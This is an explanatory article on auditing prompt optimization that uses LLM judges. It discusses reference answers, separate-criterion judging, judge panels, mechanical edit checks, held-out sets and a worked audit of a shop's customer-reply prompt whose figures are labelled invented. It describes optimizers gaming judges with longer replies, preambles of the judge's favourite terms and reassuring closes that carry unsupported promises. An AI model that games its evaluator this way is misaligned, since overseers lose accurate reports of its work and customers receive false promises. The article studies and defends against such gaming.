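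The search may then turn to those other traits. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small judge learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details needlessly and repeat recent turns word for word. The researchers added a reward based on length, but "that introduced other hacks". They give no figures and were training weights rather than selecting prompts, so this is only an anecdote. Length adjustment can also penalize useful detail, as discussed earlier.

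**Reference answers** help when the judge lacks a fact, as in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, but they don't guarantee a sound verdict. The judge in Su's training run was given the right answer and still accepted dozens of responses that didn't contain it.

A reference can also make scoring too rigid. The contract system compared the passage $A$ that the task model quoted with the passage $B$ that a reviewer had marked, using

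$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where the numerator counts the words in both passages and the denominator counts the words in either. A quotation passed at 0.5 or above. If the reviewer marked 60 words and the model quoted only the 25 that mattered, the score would be about 0.42, a failure. Wahi reports that correct quotations did fail in this way. An optimizer would have a reason to make every quotation longer, and here no judge is involved.

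**Separate checks**, like MADE's checklist, leave less room for general appeal to affect the score. The shop could go further than averaging a checklist by asking one question about promises, one about the returns rule and one about clarity, and requiring every reply to pass the first two.

A judge may score more accurately when each question gets its own call. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, optimized the instructions of a judge that rated news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured its rank correlation with expert ratings. With Qwen3 models, optimizing and running each criterion separately gave an average correlation of 0.305. Combining the best instruction for each criterion into one prompt lowered the average to 0.220, below the 0.284 of a generic prompt that just asked for ratings from 1 to 5. For consistency, meaning whether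 the summary agrees with its source, the correlation was 0.363 with separate calls and 0.105 with the combined prompt.

Their main explanation is that the judge may have given more attention to the longer instruction. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four. Combining criteria also made the feedback vaguer. When one model suggested edits for all four criteria at once, another model's rating of how well the suggestions focused on a single criterion fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10.

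But separate calls aren't always better. With DeepSeek v4 models, prompts that covered all four criteria reached between 0.409 and 0.429 after optimization, slightly above the 0.403 for separate calls. These are averages over three runs, and the study optimized judges' prompts rather than task prompts. The results support comparing a combined rubric with separate questions before relying on either.

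**Panels of judges** reduce the influence of any one judge's private biases. Suppose half of the appeal variance of 4 comes from a bias that all the judges share and half from biases private to each judge. Averaging three judges with unrelated private biases reduces the appeal variance to $2 + 2/3$ and raises the expected gain in quality from ten candidates from 0.63 to 0.71. But judges share many errors, and averaging does not remove those. In this example, no number of judges could raise the gain above 0.77, because the shared bias remains.

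The one direct test of a panel of judges in a prompt search had a poor result. Elganayni and colleagues ran a search for one task model, Qwen3-32B, and gave each answer the lowest score that any judge on the panel assigned it. The winning prompt gained 0.79 points by that measure, little more than the standard error. It gained 0.99 points when Qwen3-32B was the only judge and lost 0.78 when DeepSeek-V3 was. The searches that used a single judge had gained 4.20 and 2.79 points when scored by the same judge used in the search.

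Elganayni and colleagues blame conflicting feedback, since the judges criticized opposite faults. Taking the lowest score may have added to the problem, because an improvement raises that score only if the harshest judge rates it higher. A panel that blocks fake gains should also produce a smaller rise in score than a single judge does, so the small rise doesn't show that the legal answers were worse. Only one search used the panel. A better test would average the judges' scores, take written feedback from only one judge, and have lawyers grade the results.

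### Changing what is accepted

Wahi recommends letting the judge advise but not decide. In the contract system, a program checks each proposed edit before any model reviews it. The edit fails if it adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions, with a higher limit for an approved restructuring. It also fails if it tells the task model to open files, browse or run commands, or if it breaks the prompt's required output format. Another language model, the auditor, then reviews the wording, but it can't overrule the program. Finally, the system runs the new prompt and restores the old one if the pass rate has dropped.

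Over about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that passed the program and the auditor but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A plausible edit can do great damage, so reading it isn't enough. The count of 13 may be too generous because it includes the placeholder rubric, which the system kept until a person noticed.

These mechanical checks might not have stopped the preamble full of the judge's favourite terms, because it needs only one edit and no tools, can leave the output format intact, and raised the pass rate. Catching this kind of problem requires checks on the task itself. The shop's program could look up each order and reject a candidate whose replies offer refunds after 30 days or the wrong credit for a late parcel, however highly the judge scores them. But the program would miss faults that nobody had listed,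 and an optimizer can satisfy a mechanical rule in ways that make the writing worse, as happened with the IFEval prompts.

Some checks on an edit require reading it. Wahi's auditor checks whether a rule would still be right if every test case were replaced. A 30-day limit passes if it comes from the shop's policy but fails if the optimizer inferred it from three emails that happened to score badly, even if the wording is identical. The auditor also looks for runs of about ten words copied from a test case.

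**Frozen held-out sets** guard against a different fault. Wahi's system divides the cases once, never shows the held-out ones to the models that write or review edits, and uses only the overall pass rate on them. The similar gains described earlier on its largest suite amounted to nine of the 81 search cases and two of the 19 held-out cases. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points.

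A held-out set can't reveal the bias of the judge that scores it, however large the set is. In the earlier model of the judge score, new cases remove the part of a gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from the judge's bias. Similar gains on the old and new cases are therefore equally consistent with better work and with a preamble that raises the judge's score on every contract.

Held-out human ratings can expose such a bias. In one version of their experiment, Darshan and Divekar accepted a new judge prompt only if its average error against experts' ratings didn't rise. Without this rule, the correlation for one of the methods that optimized all four criteria fell from 0.283 to 0.184 in seven steps. With the rule, performance mostly stayed level. The rule prevented harm but couldn't supply good edits, and it required expert ratings.

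Most developers can't collect human ratings for every candidate, but they can have people grade a sample of the winning prompt's outputs before using it. The graders shouldn't know which prompt produced which output, and the outputs should appear in random order. In Soumik's small study of markdown, one volunteer chose "Response 1" with full confidence in all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, those choices split into 14 for markdown and 16 for prose, and Soumik could recognize and exclude them. If markdown had always come first, they would have looked like a unanimous preference for markdown.

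### An audit of one winning prompt

Candidate C won the shop's second round by adding thanks, numbered steps and a reassuring close. The shop now wants to know whether C should replace A, which has the returns and credit rules but none of those additions. The results below are invented.

Before looking at any replies, the shop writes down what would count against C. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends that a report on reward hacking state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for identifying an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. Here the unit is one customer email, and an exploit is any promise that the shop's records don't support. C came from a single search, so the audit's results apply to this prompt but not to the optimizer in general.

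**Matching length and format.** The shop collects 260 emails that were not used in the search and runs both prompts on them. For each email, it picks a reply from prompt A that matches the length of prompt C's reply, as in the proposed comparison of legal answers. A program then puts every reply into the same plain layout. The shop doesn't use a language model for this step because it might also correct mistakes. The judge compares the replies both as written and after matching. If C's lead is smaller after matching, length or layout produced part of it.

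**Suspect instructions can be removed.** Wahi points out that people can read a prompt but may struggle to predict what a small change in it will do. The shop therefore uses the removal test described earlier and scores C on the same emails without its reassuring close. A clerk checks the promises in all the replies against the order records, without knowing which prompt produced each reply. In the GEPA experiments, deleting the exploitative instructions preserved legitimate gains.

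| Measure on the new emails | A | C | C without reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers it to A, as written | – | 71% | 63% |
| Judge prefers it to A, matched | – | 60% | 58% |
| Replies with an unsupported promise | 2% | 8% | 2% |

C fails because of its promises, regardless of how highly the judge scores it. The shortened prompt makes no more promises than A and keeps a modest lead in the matched comparison, so the shop sends it to human graders. Graders see each pair of replies in random order, laid out as a customer would see them, with the order records alongside. They choose the reply that deals better with the customer's problem, or call a tie.

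**How many pairs do they need?** Let $p$ be the share of decisive choices, leaving out ties, that favour the new prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

decisive choices. For $p = 0.6$, that is 194. People called 24% of Soumik's MT-Bench pairs ties, so the shop should plan for about a quarter, which brings the total to roughly 260 emails. A preference of only 55% would take about 780 decisive choices, and the shop may decide that so small an improvement isn't worth the expense.

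Graders' mistakes make a good prompt look weaker. If the new reply is really better in 70% of pairs and a grader spots the better reply three times out of four, the expected share is

$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.6$$

A set of 194 decisive choices is enough to detect a prompt that is better on 70% of emails, but not one that is better on 60%. The formula assumes the choices are independent, so having another grader judge the same pair improves accuracy but doesn't count as another email.

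Suppose the graders prefer the shortened prompt in 118 of 194 decisive choices, or 61%. The 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 68%, so the shop can adopt the shortened prompt with some confidence. If the graders instead split evenly, the shop should keep A, because their choices would not support the shortened prompt's remaining lead in the judge's scores.

The shop should use new emails for its next audit and be careful about what feedback it gives the optimizer model. Wahi's system returns the auditor's objections to the model that writes the edits and allows it up to three attempts. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be a real improvement or may only be more likely to satisfy the auditor. The same problem could arise with human graders if the shop feeds their comments into the search and then asks the same people to approve the result.
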